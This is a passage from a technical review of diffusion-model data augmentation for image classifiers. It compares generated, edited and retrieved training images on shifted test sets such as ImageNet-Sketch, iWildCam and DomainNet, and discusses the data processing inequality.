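With the photo template, the gain was 7.1 points on Sketch and 9.7 on R, compared with 19.8 and 21.4 with all 80 templates. More than half of the gain on both sets therefore came from templates other than the photo one. Changing "photo" to "rendition" in the caption raised the photo template's gain by another 10.6 points on Sketch and 8.3 on R.

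Prompting Stable Diffusion for renditions is reasonable if a designer expects the model to encounter them. It resembles stain jitter, with a caption in place of the colour formula. But a target domain is no longer unseen if someone names it while making the training data. The results on Sketch and R show that Stable Diffusion can supply training images for a domain that is named in the prompt. V2 and ObjectNet are better tests of shifts that nobody names, and the mixture's effective robustness was 0.5 points on V2 and 2.3 points on ObjectNet.

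The gains from the photo template are still unexplained. Stable Diffusion may sometimes return a stylized picture when prompted for a photo, or the added photographs may have made the classifiers better at recognizing shapes.

An experiment without captions points in the same direction. In *MixDiff*, Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues generated variations of photographs with a version of Stable Diffusion that takes an image instead of text. They pretrained a ResNet-50 contrastively, pairing each photograph with its variation, and then trained a linear classifier on real images. Compared with pretraining on the usual pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, this raised accuracy from 14.1% to 22.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, from 23.7% to 35.0% on ImageNet-R, and from 14.6% to 19.7% on ObjectNet.

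However, accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 63.3% to 67.9%. According to the formula from Crabbé and colleagues, this alone should raise average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 3.0 points. The actual gain was 6.0 points, so about half of it was effective robustness. Nobody had asked the generator for sketches, but it had probably been trained on many.

When Bansal and Grover generated variations from images alone, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by only 3.6 points. Their table lists accuracy on ImageNet-R as 50.0%, almost no gain, but the row's reported average would require about 59.4%, so the 50.0% may be a misprint.

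### Cheaper augmentations and a generator limited to ImageNet

Distorting real photographs can achieve much of the same effect. DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues, passes each photograph through an image-to-image network whose weights and activations it randomly distorts. PixMix mixes photographs with fractals and other patterns. Bansal and Grover compared both methods with Stable Diffusion on the same 100 classes. They also included a diffusion model that was trained only on ImageNet and takes a class label instead of a caption.

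| Added images | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 42.3 |
| PixMix | 32.7 | 56.6 | 73.7 | 43.9 |
| DeepAugment | 45.2 | 67.2 | 76.5 | 44.9 |
| ImageNet-only generator | 27.9 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 46.1 |
| Stable Diffusion | 48.4 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 47.5 |

Stable Diffusion did best on Sketch, R and ObjectNet, but DeepAugment did slightly better on V2. On Sketch and R, DeepAugment achieved more than four fifths of Stable Diffusion's gain. The margins on R and ObjectNet are less certain than they look, because only 19 of the 100 classes appear in R and 13 in ObjectNet.

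The generator trained only on ImageNet didn't help on Sketch, presumably because it had seen very few sketches, which suggests that Stable Diffusion's gain there came from its outside data. On ObjectNet, the ImageNet-only generator added 3.8 points, compared with 5.2 for Stable Diffusion, so most of that gain did not require outside data. Bansal and Grover did not test real sketches from Stable Diffusion's training data, which might have helped as much as the generated ones.

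### Why fine-tuning the generator reduced the gain

Adding generated images to the real ones did not help on average after Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNet, which should make its images look more like the real training set. Averaged over the four sets, ResNeXt-50 scored 44.1% with real images only, 50.6% with images from the original generator added and 43.3% with images from the fine-tuned one added instead. The fine-tuned generator's images raised accuracy on Sketch by only 3.2 points and slightly lowered it on the other three sets. Used without real images, they trained a better ImageNet classifier than the original generator's images, with an accuracy of 38.1% instead of 32.4%.

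This fits the condition that an added example must cover variation the training set lacks, since fine-tuning a generator on photographs moves its output closer to the classifier's existing training data. But the comparison may have changed the prompts as well as the generator. Bansal and Grover describe prompting the fine-tuned model with class labels and do not mention the 80 templates in that experiment. If the model was never prompted for a sketch, the loss on Sketch and R is partly due to the prompts. The fine-tuned model might also have produced photographs when prompted for sketches, so a test with identical prompts would be useful.

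The low ImageNet accuracy of classifiers trained only on generated data also depends on the generator. Bansal and Grover cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on images from a fine-tuned version of Imagen, Google's image generator, reached 67%. They attribute the gap between this and their own 38.1% to the quality of the generators.

### Damaging and repairing real photographs

A diffusion model can also augment a photograph without generating a new scene. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, in *DiffAug* (2024), used a model trained only on ImageNet and did the following with each training photograph:

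1. They picked a noise level t at random from the whole range.
2. They mixed the photograph with noise to that level, which gives xₜ.
3. The diffusion model estimated the noise once, and they subtracted it: x̂ = xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂, where ε̂ is the estimate.
4. They trained the classifier on x̂ with the photograph's label, as well as on the usual training images.

Ordinary sampling repeats the third step many times and ends with a sharp image. Doing the step only once gives an average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. This average is close to the original photograph when there is little noise, but it becomes blurry when there is a lot, and a dog may look more like a building.

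The label is then wrong or at least unsupported, but Sastry and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the images with the worst labels are visibly poor. The classifier can learn to make less confident predictions on blurry images without learning anything false about dogs. Consistent with this, networks trained with DiffAug were less confident on heavily noised images than those trained without it. A sharp image with the wrong label would lack this cue, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues did not use more denoising steps.

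They also retested the images that Bansal and Grover had released, by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on them together with ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ImageNet-C at its most severe level of damage. AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of a photograph.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 17.9 | 36.2 |
| DiffAug | 76.0 | 20.9 | 37.6 |
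| Stable Diffusion images | 75.5 | 17.6 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion images and DiffAug | 75.0 | 20.2 | 50.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| DeepAugment, AugMix and DiffAug | 75.7 | 41.2 | 47.1 |

The retest found the same pattern as the earlier work. The Stable Diffusion images raised accuracy by 13.1 points on ImageNet-R and from 24.1% to 35.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, but not on ImageNet-C, where Bansal and Grover had found a gain of only 1.3 points. DiffAug, by contrast, helped somewhat with damaged photographs but little with renditions, as one would expect from a method that blurs existing photographs.

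DeepAugment with AugMix was far better on ImageNet-C than either diffusion method and came within 2.5 points of the Stable Diffusion images on ImageNet-R. But the DeepAugment and AugMix network was trained for 180 passes over the data, while Sastry and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network on the Stable Diffusion images for only ten.

The main results for DiffAug include a change at test time, which makes them look larger. Sastry and colleagues also diffused and denoised each test image at several noise levels and averaged the predictions. With this procedure, the ResNet-50 trained with DiffAug scored 32.2% on ImageNet-C, 14.4 points above standard training and testing. The same procedure raised the ordinary ResNet-50 to 27.1% without any new training, so about nine of the 14.4 points came from the change in testing.

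Sastry and colleagues also added 50,000 finished images from generators trained only on ImageNet, in four variants. Accuracy on ImageNet-R never changed by more than about half a point. They conclude that such images do not improve robustness, but 50,000 images are too few for a fair comparison with the 1.3 million from Stable Diffusion, since they enlarge ImageNet by only 4%.

### Painting over generated textures

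*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) combined generated images with style transfer to make classifiers robust to corruptions. The researchers started from the idea that generated objects have good shapes but flawed textures, so they gave many of the generated images, and some of the real ones, the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Their procedure changes the style of an image's features much as MixStyle does, but then decodes the features back into an image. They also used TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a colour change, at random strength.

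The experiments used small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The versions marked C are corrupted in the same way as ImageNet-C. The table gives the best accuracy from three runs, in percent. Every training pass used the same number of images, so generated images replaced real ones.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
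|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Generated images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Style transfer and TrivialAugment account for most of the robustness. Adding generated images to them gained only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C, which could partly be luck, since the best of three runs doesn't show how much the results varied. Used alone, generated images raised accuracy about as much on clean photographs as on corrupted ones, so they mostly improved the classifier in general.

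The gain on TinyImageNet-C was larger, at 3.6 points. But the TinyImageNet generator had trained on a low-resolution version of the full ImageNet, which has many more photographs than TinyImageNet. The CIFAR generators had no extra data.

Siedel and colleagues reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C with longer training and further augmentations. With longer training alone, they reached 50.2% on TinyImageNet-C according to their results table, or 50.9% according to their abstract. NoisyMix, the best earlier method, uses no generated images and scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% on the three benchmarks when they trained it for equally long.

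The study's results are another reason not to judge generated images by how closely they resemble the training set. Stylizing half of the generated CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, which would normally count as a loss of quality, but robustness was highest at that setting. In Bansal and Grover's experiment, too, the generator closer to ImageNet was less useful for augmentation.

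Siedel and colleagues identify a data leak in how they chose the share of generated images. They chose it by accuracy on a fifth of the training set held back for validation, but the generators had already trained on images from that fifth. The generated images therefore resembled the validation images more than they should have, which favoured using too many generated images.

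## Editing real photographs into new settings

Bansal and Grover generated their extra images from captions alone. Another approach uses a diffusion model to change the setting of a labelled training photograph, for example by moving a zebra from a dry field to a lakeside. The edited image keeps the photograph's label and much of its detail. On wildlife-camera images, editing has given larger gains than generating from text, but the best-known of these results relied on pictures from the test cameras.

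### How strongly to edit

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the procedure behind most of these methods. They wanted to turn rough strokes of colour into realistic pictures, and they did so by starting the denoising from a partly noised image. Editing a photograph x with a model that normally takes T denoising steps works as follows:

1. Choose a strength s between 0 and 1.
2. Mix x with noise to the level t = sT, as in training. In the mixture xₜ, the photograph has weight √aₜ.
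3. Denoise xₜ under a prompt for the new setting, such as "a zebra near a lake". This takes sT steps, so at strength 0.4 a 50-step model runs only the last 20.
4. Keep the label of x.

Suppose aₜ is 0.4 at a moderate strength and 0.01 at a high one. The photograph's weight in the mixture is then 0.63 and 0.1, respectively. Noise hides fine detail before it hides the overall layout, so a weak edit leaves the zebra in the same place with roughly the same shape, but it hardly changes the field behind it either. A strong edit may produce a convincing lake, but the generator also redraws the zebra, and the label is correct only if the generator can draw zebras accurately. Stable Diffusion can, but it often fails on a particular species of thrasher.

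Meng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the squared distance between the original and the edited image stays below a limit that grows with the amount of noise. For paintings made of strokes, noise strengths from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. Later comparisons found that the best strength varies much more in augmentation.

### ALIA: captions, edits and two filters

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, automated the choice of settings. Their method, ALIA, has four stages:

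1. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each image. The captions may get the species wrong, since only the surroundings matter.
2. GPT-4 receives 200 of the captions and condenses them into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that do not mention the class. One of the results was "near a large body of water in the middle of a field".
3. Stable Diffusion edits the training images under these descriptions, with the class name added back.
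4. Two filters remove failed edits, and a random sample of the rest joins the training set.

The first filter uses CLIP to discard images that no longer look like the right kind of object, such as a bird. The second uses a classifier f trained on the original images. For each class y, the filter sets a threshold t_y, the average probability that f gives to y on training images of that class. It discards an edited image if f gives the predicted class ŷ a probability of at least t_ŷ.

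For example, suppose the threshold is 0.9 for both zebras and giraffes. If f gives an edited zebra a 95% probability of being a zebra, the edit probably changed too little to be useful. If f gives it a 95% probability of being a giraffe, the edit probably damaged the animal. The filter discards both images and keeps those for which f's highest class probability is below 0.9.

The filter could also discard the most useful images. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in the version that Dunlap and colleagues used, every training waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land. A classifier trained on this set may be confident that a waterbird in a forest is a landbird. The filter would then remove a correct image that could have taught the classifier not to rely on the background. But filtering raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.2% to 71.4%,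 a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

### Results on two wildlife cameras

For iWildCam, Dunlap and colleagues used a subset with seven classes, 6,052 training images and about 8,500 test images from two new cameras. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They added 2,224 real photographs to the training set in one condition and the same number of generated images in the others. CutMix, one of the baselines, pastes a patch of one training image into another. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

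| Addition to training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5 |
| RandAugment | 73.0 |
| Real photographs from other cameras | 74.1 |
| Images generated from text alone | 75.6 |
| CutMix | 77.6 |
| Edits with a hand-written prompt, unfiltered | 79.9 |
| Edits with ALIA's prompts, unfiltered | 82.6 |
| ALIA with filtering | 84.9 |

ALIA scored 17.4 points higher than standard training and 10.8 points higher than training with the real photographs. Its accuracy depended heavily on how strong the edits were, reaching only about 76% with weaker edits and looser adherence to the prompt. The comparison did not include copy-paste augmentation, which also gives animals new backgrounds.

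The 8,500 test images come from only two cameras, so a third camera could give a quite different result. Class frequencies also differ between the training and test images, and new backgrounds do not correct this difference. Impalas make up 16% of the training images and 54% of the test images, while empty scenes fall from 37% to under 2%.

On Waterbirds, ALIA reached 71.4% accuracy, about seven points above the other augmentation methods but below the baseline with added real images. Those images all showed the two combinations missing from the original training data, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Editing from a noised image damaged or removed the birds, so Dunlap and colleagues switched to InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that follows instructions such as "put the bird in the forest". On iWildCam, the same switch lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 76.2%.

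### Whether the captions came from training or test images

For iWildCam, Dunlap and colleagues captioned empty photographs from the two test cameras, although they present ALIA as a method that captions the training set. They did not train the classifier on these photographs, but they acknowledge that using them may partly explain why ALIA beat the real data. Since the two cameras were not unseen, this is domain adaptation by the definitions used here. The setup is realistic, because a new camera records empty scenes from its first day.

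The real photographs came from a third group of cameras, used for neither training nor testing. The experiment therefore compared images edited to resemble those from the two test cameras with real pictures of other places. It does not show that edited images are better than real ones from the test cameras.

The hand-written prompt, "a camera trap photo of a [class] in the wild", contains nothing specific to the test cameras, but it still gave 12.4 of the 17.4 points gained. Replacing it with ALIA's prompts added 2.7 points, less than the 4.2-point spread between runs. So most of the gain seems to come from editing itself, and leakage through the test captions was probably small. Waterbirds had less need for outside captions because both backgrounds already appear in the training set.

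Dunlap and colleagues posted a notice in their code repository reporting a bug in how they saved checkpoints and saying that they were rerunning the experiments. In the new runs, ordinary augmentation beat ALIA on CUB, a set of bird photographs without a deliberate shift. Generating images from text beat ALIA on a set of aeroplanes when the classifier was a ResNet-50, and they replaced that set with Waterbirds. The October 2023 version of the paper already includes Waterbirds and the weaker CUB result, so its figures may be the corrected ones, but this isn't clear from the notice.

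### Steering the prompts by the classifier's errors

ALIA writes its prompts once, without checking whether the resulting images are difficult for the classifier. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, adjust the prompts by gradient descent instead:

1. They take a photograph and a mask that outlines the animal. During denoising they keep restoring the animal from the original, so that only the surroundings change.
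2. They use a prompt made of placeholder words, ten for iWildCam, whose numerical codes w are free to vary.
3. They run the classifier f on the edited image x̃ and work backwards through the denoising steps to find how w should change.
4. They update w and repeat, for up to 10,000 steps.

The objective is

min over w of E[L_adv(f(x̃), y) + L_CLIP(x̃, w)]

L_adv is low when the classifier f does badly. On Waterbirds, it is the negative of the usual loss. This choice failed on iWildCam because the generator sometimes added a second animal, such as an elephant next to a giraffe. Yeo and colleagues therefore rewarded uncertainty there, using a loss that is lowest when f gives every class equal probability.

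The second term, L_CLIP, pulls the images towards the target distribution. For iWildCam, it compares the CLIP embedding of each edited image with the average embedding of unlabelled target photographs. These were 256 photographs from the two test cameras, with 64 taken by day and 64 by night at each. Because the method uses photographs from the test cameras, it too is domain adaptation, and it uses more target information than ALIA did.

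Yeo and colleagues used the same iWildCam subset and the same number of added images. The table gives accuracy in percent for two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Prompts for the added images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("a camera trap photo of a [class]") | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Steered with the ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Steered with the ViT | 83.9 | 77.2 |

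They conclude that steering tailors images to a particular classifier. The ViT results support this, since the ViT gained 4.1 points from images steered for it and nothing from those steered for the ResNet. But the ResNet did equally well with either set, so its 11-point gain did not depend on images that targeted its own weaknesses.

In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the steered images also led to higher accuracy than images made with ALIA's prompts, especially when few images were generated. Generating less data lowered accuracy by 1–3 points with steering and by 9 points with ALIA's prompts. Yeo and colleagues described ALIA as a method that captions images from the test distribution, reused its published prompts and left out its confidence filter. The filter would have rejected many of the steered images, which are meant to mislead the classifier. ALIA's published accuracy of 84.9%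 is slightly above the 84.0% they reported for steering, so which method ranks higher depends on whose run of ALIA is used.

Without any target information, prompts guided by the classifier's uncertainty did better than neutral prompts on iWildCam. On Waterbirds, they did worse once many images were added, probably because the unusual scenes they produced looked nothing like the target.

The method also did well on depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance of each point in a photograph. Here the generator was given the correct depth map, so it could change a room's appearance without changing its shape. Training on images from prompts steered only by the network's errors lowered its error on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from 4.93 to 4.36, and to 4.20 when editing also started from the original photograph. Training on images made with the prompt "room" raised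 it to 5.03. The error on clean images rose slightly with the steered prompts, from 2.35 to 2.49, or to 2.59 when editing started from the original. No target images influenced these prompts, so this result is closer to domain generalization than those on iWildCam.

### Rerunning the methods under one protocol

By 2026 there were many editing methods, which their designers had tested with different generators, classifiers and datasets. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, reimplemented seven of them in one framework, UniDiffDA. ALIA and the method of Yeo and colleagues were not among them. The framework divides each method into three parts:

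- Fine-tuning determines whether the generator first learns from the training images. It can learn a new word for each class, or change some of its own weights as well.
- Generation covers the prompt, the strength and any mixing of images.
- Utilization determines how the classifier uses the results. It can train on real and generated images together, or on generated images that replace real ones, either always or at random.

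All methods used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and generated five images for each real one. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 on three tasks: Caltech-101 (everyday objects, 25 images per class), Birds (the CUB photographs, ten per class) and blood cells (25 per class).

| Method | How it makes images | Caltech-101 | Birds | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | – | 49.95 | 69.94 | 77.67 |
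| Real Guidance | Plain editing with an unchanged generator | 67.20 | 69.94 | 86.67 |
| GIF | Editing with optimized noise and varied style words | 76.11 | 67.76 | 87.25 |
| DiffuseMix | Changes of style, spliced with the original image | 62.74 | 68.44 | – |
| DA-Fusion | Editing with a learned word for each class | 67.65 | 70.91 | 80.76 |
| Diff-Aug | Editing with learned words and a fine-tuned generator | 72.35 | 71.83 | 79.06 |
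| Diff-Mix | As Diff-Aug, but turns one class into another | 75.80 | 73.56 | 70.44 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the task. GIF raised accuracy on Caltech-101 by 26 points but lowered it on Birds. Diff-Mix was best on Birds, but on blood cells it was seven points worse than adding no generated images. The best methods on blood cells were plain, weak editing and GIF, this time with a fine-tuned generator. Li and colleagues attribute this to small differences between cell types, which the generator can't learn from so few images. On a set of 810 species of plants, animals and fungi, all four methods they tried reduced accuracy, by three to nine points.

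The gains also depend on how little prior training the classifier has had. The Caltech-101 classifier was trained from scratch, and the enlarged dataset also meant that it trained for longer. The best method added 3.6 points on Birds, where the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet.

The best strength varied just as much. On Caltech-101, increasing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raised Real Guidance from 55.0% to 65.4%, since the generator can draw everyday objects without fine-tuning. On Birds, a generator that had not been fine-tuned needed a strength of 0.1 to preserve the species, which made its edits almost copies of the originals. Fine-tuned generators could usually work at 0.9. For the medical images, most methods did best at 0.3.

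Newer generators did not solve the problem. Replacing Stable Diffusion v1.5 with v3.5 lowered Diff-Aug's accuracy from 60.4% to 44.7% on Birds with five images per class. The newer model's pictures looked better but lost details that distinguish the species. Filtering out doubtful images also often failed to help, partly because it removed difficult but correct ones. Li and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

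### DomainNet: from photographs to drawings

Caltech-101, Birds and the blood-cell dataset each take their training and test images from the same source, so those results concern scarce data more than shift. DomainNet is the exception in the study, because Li and colleagues trained on 20 photographs per class and tested on both photographs and the five other domains. The table gives accuracy in percent.

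| Method | Photographs | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | 24.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Real Guidance | 42.1 | 22.4 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| GIF | 46.8 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| DiffuseMix | 32.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Diff-Aug | 48.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7 | 31.6 | 11.0 | 24.7 | 5.0 | 24.9 |

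Every method helped in every domain. Diff-Mix raised average accuracy over the five new domains from 3.4% to 19.4%. But Diff-Mix also doubled accuracy on photographs, so part of the gain comes from a better classifier overall. As a rough estimate, if general improvement raised the logit of accuracy, the scale used for effective robustness, equally on old and new domains, accuracy on the new domains would have reached about 10%. Diff-Mix reached nearly twice that, which suggests a real gain in robustness, although nobody has fitted a baseline for classifiers this weak.

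Diff-Mix and Diff-Aug use the same fine-tuned generator, so it doesn't explain the ten-point difference between them on sketches. Diff-Mix can, for example, redraw a boat in a photograph as a dog but keep the sea behind it. Such images weaken the link between a class and its usual background, which may help with sketches because they often have no background.

Li and colleagues used no target images in training, and they stress that the target data were completely unseen. But for this experiment they changed the prompts to "a [domain] image of a [class]", which names the target domain, as some of Bansal and Grover's templates did. The gains were large for clipart, paintings and sketches, which Stable Diffusion can draw, and small for quick drawings, which it apparently can't imitate well.

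The DomainNet comparison also lacks Mixup and CutMix, which the study included for its other main tasks, and it has no hand-designed style changes. It therefore shows that editing beats adding nothing, but not how much of the gain a simpler method could have achieved.

### Camouflage and the realism of edits

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (September 2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues compared image editing with a crude control, which was to cover parts of the images with black bars. They trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, using 360 images without camouflage, and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Two recent editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, added camouflage to the training images from written instructions.

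The scores below are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, which measures how accurately a model names vehicles and draws boxes around them. Edited or barred images made up a quarter of the training data. The multi-spectral camouflage changes a vehicle's surface but mostly preserves its outline.

| Added images | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
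| None | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen edits after fine-tuning | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The baseline detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and about 30 points lower on camouflaged ones. Training with the Qwen edits recovered 13 of these points, and training with black bars recovered six. Almost half of the gain therefore came from training on partly hidden vehicles, which doesn't require realistic edits.

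Results also depended on how closely the edits resembled real camouflage. Both models produced plausible leaves and nets, although Qwen followed the instructions better and preserved the shapes of the vehicles. Neither could draw multi-spectral camouflage from a description, and their edits lowered the score for this type. Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each containing a real photograph of a vehicle with this camouflage and a copy from which Qwen had removed it. The score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half of the training data were edited, compared with 75.4 for the baseline.

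Qwen's lead over black bars is less secure than it looks in the table, because Stein and colleagues focused on the share of edited images that scored best in their tests. With half of the training data edited, Qwen trailed the bars by 61.5 to 62.8. With three quarters edited, it led again, by 63.8 to 57.8. Its lead on foliage is more consistent and held at every share.

The experiment with written instructions used no pictures of the target condition, but its designers knew that the shift would be camouflage and refined their prompts by eye. The fine-tuned version used pictures of real camouflaged vehicles that were not in the test set. Its gain on multi-spectral camouflage therefore came from a few examples of the target condition, from which the editing model could copy the camouflage onto hundreds of other photographs.

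## Whether generated images add anything to the data behind them

Every generator depends on its training data, just as the fine-tuned camouflage edits relied on a few real photographs. If Stable Diffusion's pictures of an aircraft help a classifier, the photographs of that aircraft in Stable Diffusion's training set might help just as much. Testing this requires a retrieval baseline, which is a classifier trained on real images selected from the generator's training data instead of on generated images. None of the experiments on shifted data described so far included one.

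If the generator was trained only on the classifier's own training set, there are no other images to retrieve, so the natural baseline is ordinary augmentation of that set.

### Generated and retrieved aircraft

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, built their comparison around Stable Diffusion v1.5 because its upstream data, the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, were public. Earlier work had compared generated images of a task's classes with the whole of LAION-2B, and the generated images had won. That could have been because they were aimed at the task, whereas LAION-2B was not. To separate the two effects, Geng and colleagues aimed both sets at the task:

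1. For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class name, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom", and Stable Diffusion drew the images.
2. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions with CLIP embeddings close to it. They chose between the two kinds of search by validation accuracy, and removed images that resembled the test images.
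3. From each set, they kept the 30% of images per class that CLIP matched best to the class name.
4. They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other.
5. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using the task's own training images.

The five tasks were ImageNet, textures, flowers, car models and aircraft models. Generated images helped most on aircraft, where the accuracies were as follows.

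| Images for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

Fine-tuning on generated images raised accuracy by 3.8 points, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs raised it by 17.8. The search found only 139,000 suitable photographs, whereas a generator can keep producing images, and accuracy was still rising at 500,000 generated images. But matching the accuracy reached with 15,000 photographs took about 33 times as many generated images and about 33 times as much computing for the fine-tuning. Even then, the encoder fine-tuned on generated images was worse at naming aircraft without step 5, scoring 28.9% against 39.5% for the encoder fine-tuned on photographs.

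On the other four tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones. Generated images sometimes lowered accuracy without step 5, while retrieved images never did. Adding generated aircraft images to all the retrieved ones also lowered accuracy, so the two sets did not complement each other.

Wrong details in the generated images explain part of the difference. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew a different arrangement. The CLIP filter didn't catch these errors, and on average it scored generated images higher than retrieved ones. Geng and colleagues also noised and denoised the retrieved photographs using the procedure of Meng and colleagues, which adds the generator's blur and other artifacts but preserves much of the content. Any amount of this editing lowered accuracy on aircraft. But photographs edited at a strength of 0.5 trained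 a better classifier than images generated from text, so artifacts were not the only problem. This may also help explain why editing beat text-only generation on wildlife cameras.

Burg, Wenzel and colleagues had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation* (2023). Adapting a diffusion model to the task's own images worked better than simple prompting, but retrieving the nearest neighbours from the model's pretraining data worked better still. According to Geng and colleagues, retrieval did better when real training images were scarce, but generated and retrieved images did equally well when the training set was all of ImageNet.

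Geng and colleagues also cite a medical experiment in which generated images beat images retrieved from LAION. But the researchers had first adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images, so the generator had information that the retrieval baseline, which used only LAION, lacked.

### The data processing inequality

The case against generated images has a theoretical form. Let W be whatever the classifier has to learn about the world, U the upstream data and S the generated images. The argument has three premises:

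1. The generator learns from U, and sampling adds only random noise, so S depends on W only through U.
2. If S depends on W only through U, then I(W; S) ≤ I(W; U), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality.
3. The classifier could train on U directly.

So a learner that makes full use of U can gain nothing from S. The second premise is a theorem, but the other two can be disputed.

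One objection to the first premise is that prompts can bring in information from elsewhere. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote the captions, and Stable Diffusion processed them with a text encoder trained on a different collection. A person who asks for a vehicle under a camouflage net also adds knowledge of the target. But a search query can carry some of the same knowledge, so this objection is not by itself a reason to prefer generation over retrieval.

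Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the third premise fails when the upstream data are private or proprietary. Retrieval is then impossible, and generated images may be the only way to use what those data contain.

Even if all three premises hold, the inequality does not show whether retrieved or generated images are more informative. It compares the generated set S with all of U, but a retrieved set R is also only a part of U, so I(W; R) ≤ I(W; U) as well. A generator might, for example, combine a zebra from one photograph with a snowy field from another, giving a picture that no search would find. Geng and colleagues propose generating such missing combinations, and cite research suggesting that generators may be better at combining concepts than classifiers trained on the same data.

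Real learners also don't make full use of their data. The CLIP encoder in this experiment had been pretrained on LAION-2B, the same collection the retrieved aircraft images came from. Fine-tuning on 139,000 images from that collection still raised accuracy by 17.8 points, although by the standard of the inequality they contained nothing new. The gain came from selecting the relevant images out of two billion. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about two ways of using upstream data for fine-tuning, but the inequality alone would not have predicted its result.

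### The missing comparison under shift

Geng and colleagues tested on each task's ordinary test images and left robustness to future work. Since then, nobody seems to have published a study that compared generated images with retrieved ones on shifted data, though a few studies come close.

*Real-Fake* (2023) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Training on enough generated images alone gave better results under shift than training on the real images in the ImageNet training set. This doesn't show that generated images can outperform the data the generator was trained on.

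Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues also did not compare generated images with real ones from the generator's training data. They found that a network pretrained contrastively on generated images alone did better on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than one pretrained on real photographs. They attribute this to the two test sets having properties similar to those of generated images. Real sketches from the generator's training data would presumably be at least as similar to the test sets. Bansal and Grover reported gains on the same two test sets, also without this comparison.

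Retrieval would probably do well for sketches and renditions, because the web has plenty of captioned drawings and real drawings have no generator artifacts. Neither method would have an unfair advantage, since searching for "a sketch of a lighthouse" names the target domain as explicitly as prompting for one.

For wildlife cameras, the outcome is harder to guess. A search may find very few photographs of impalas taken at night by a fixed camera, whereas an editing model can start from the impalas in the training set. In the closest existing result, ALIA's edited images did better than real photographs from other cameras, but those photographs weren't chosen to resemble the test cameras' images, as they would be in a targeted search.

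### Generators that see only the classifier's data

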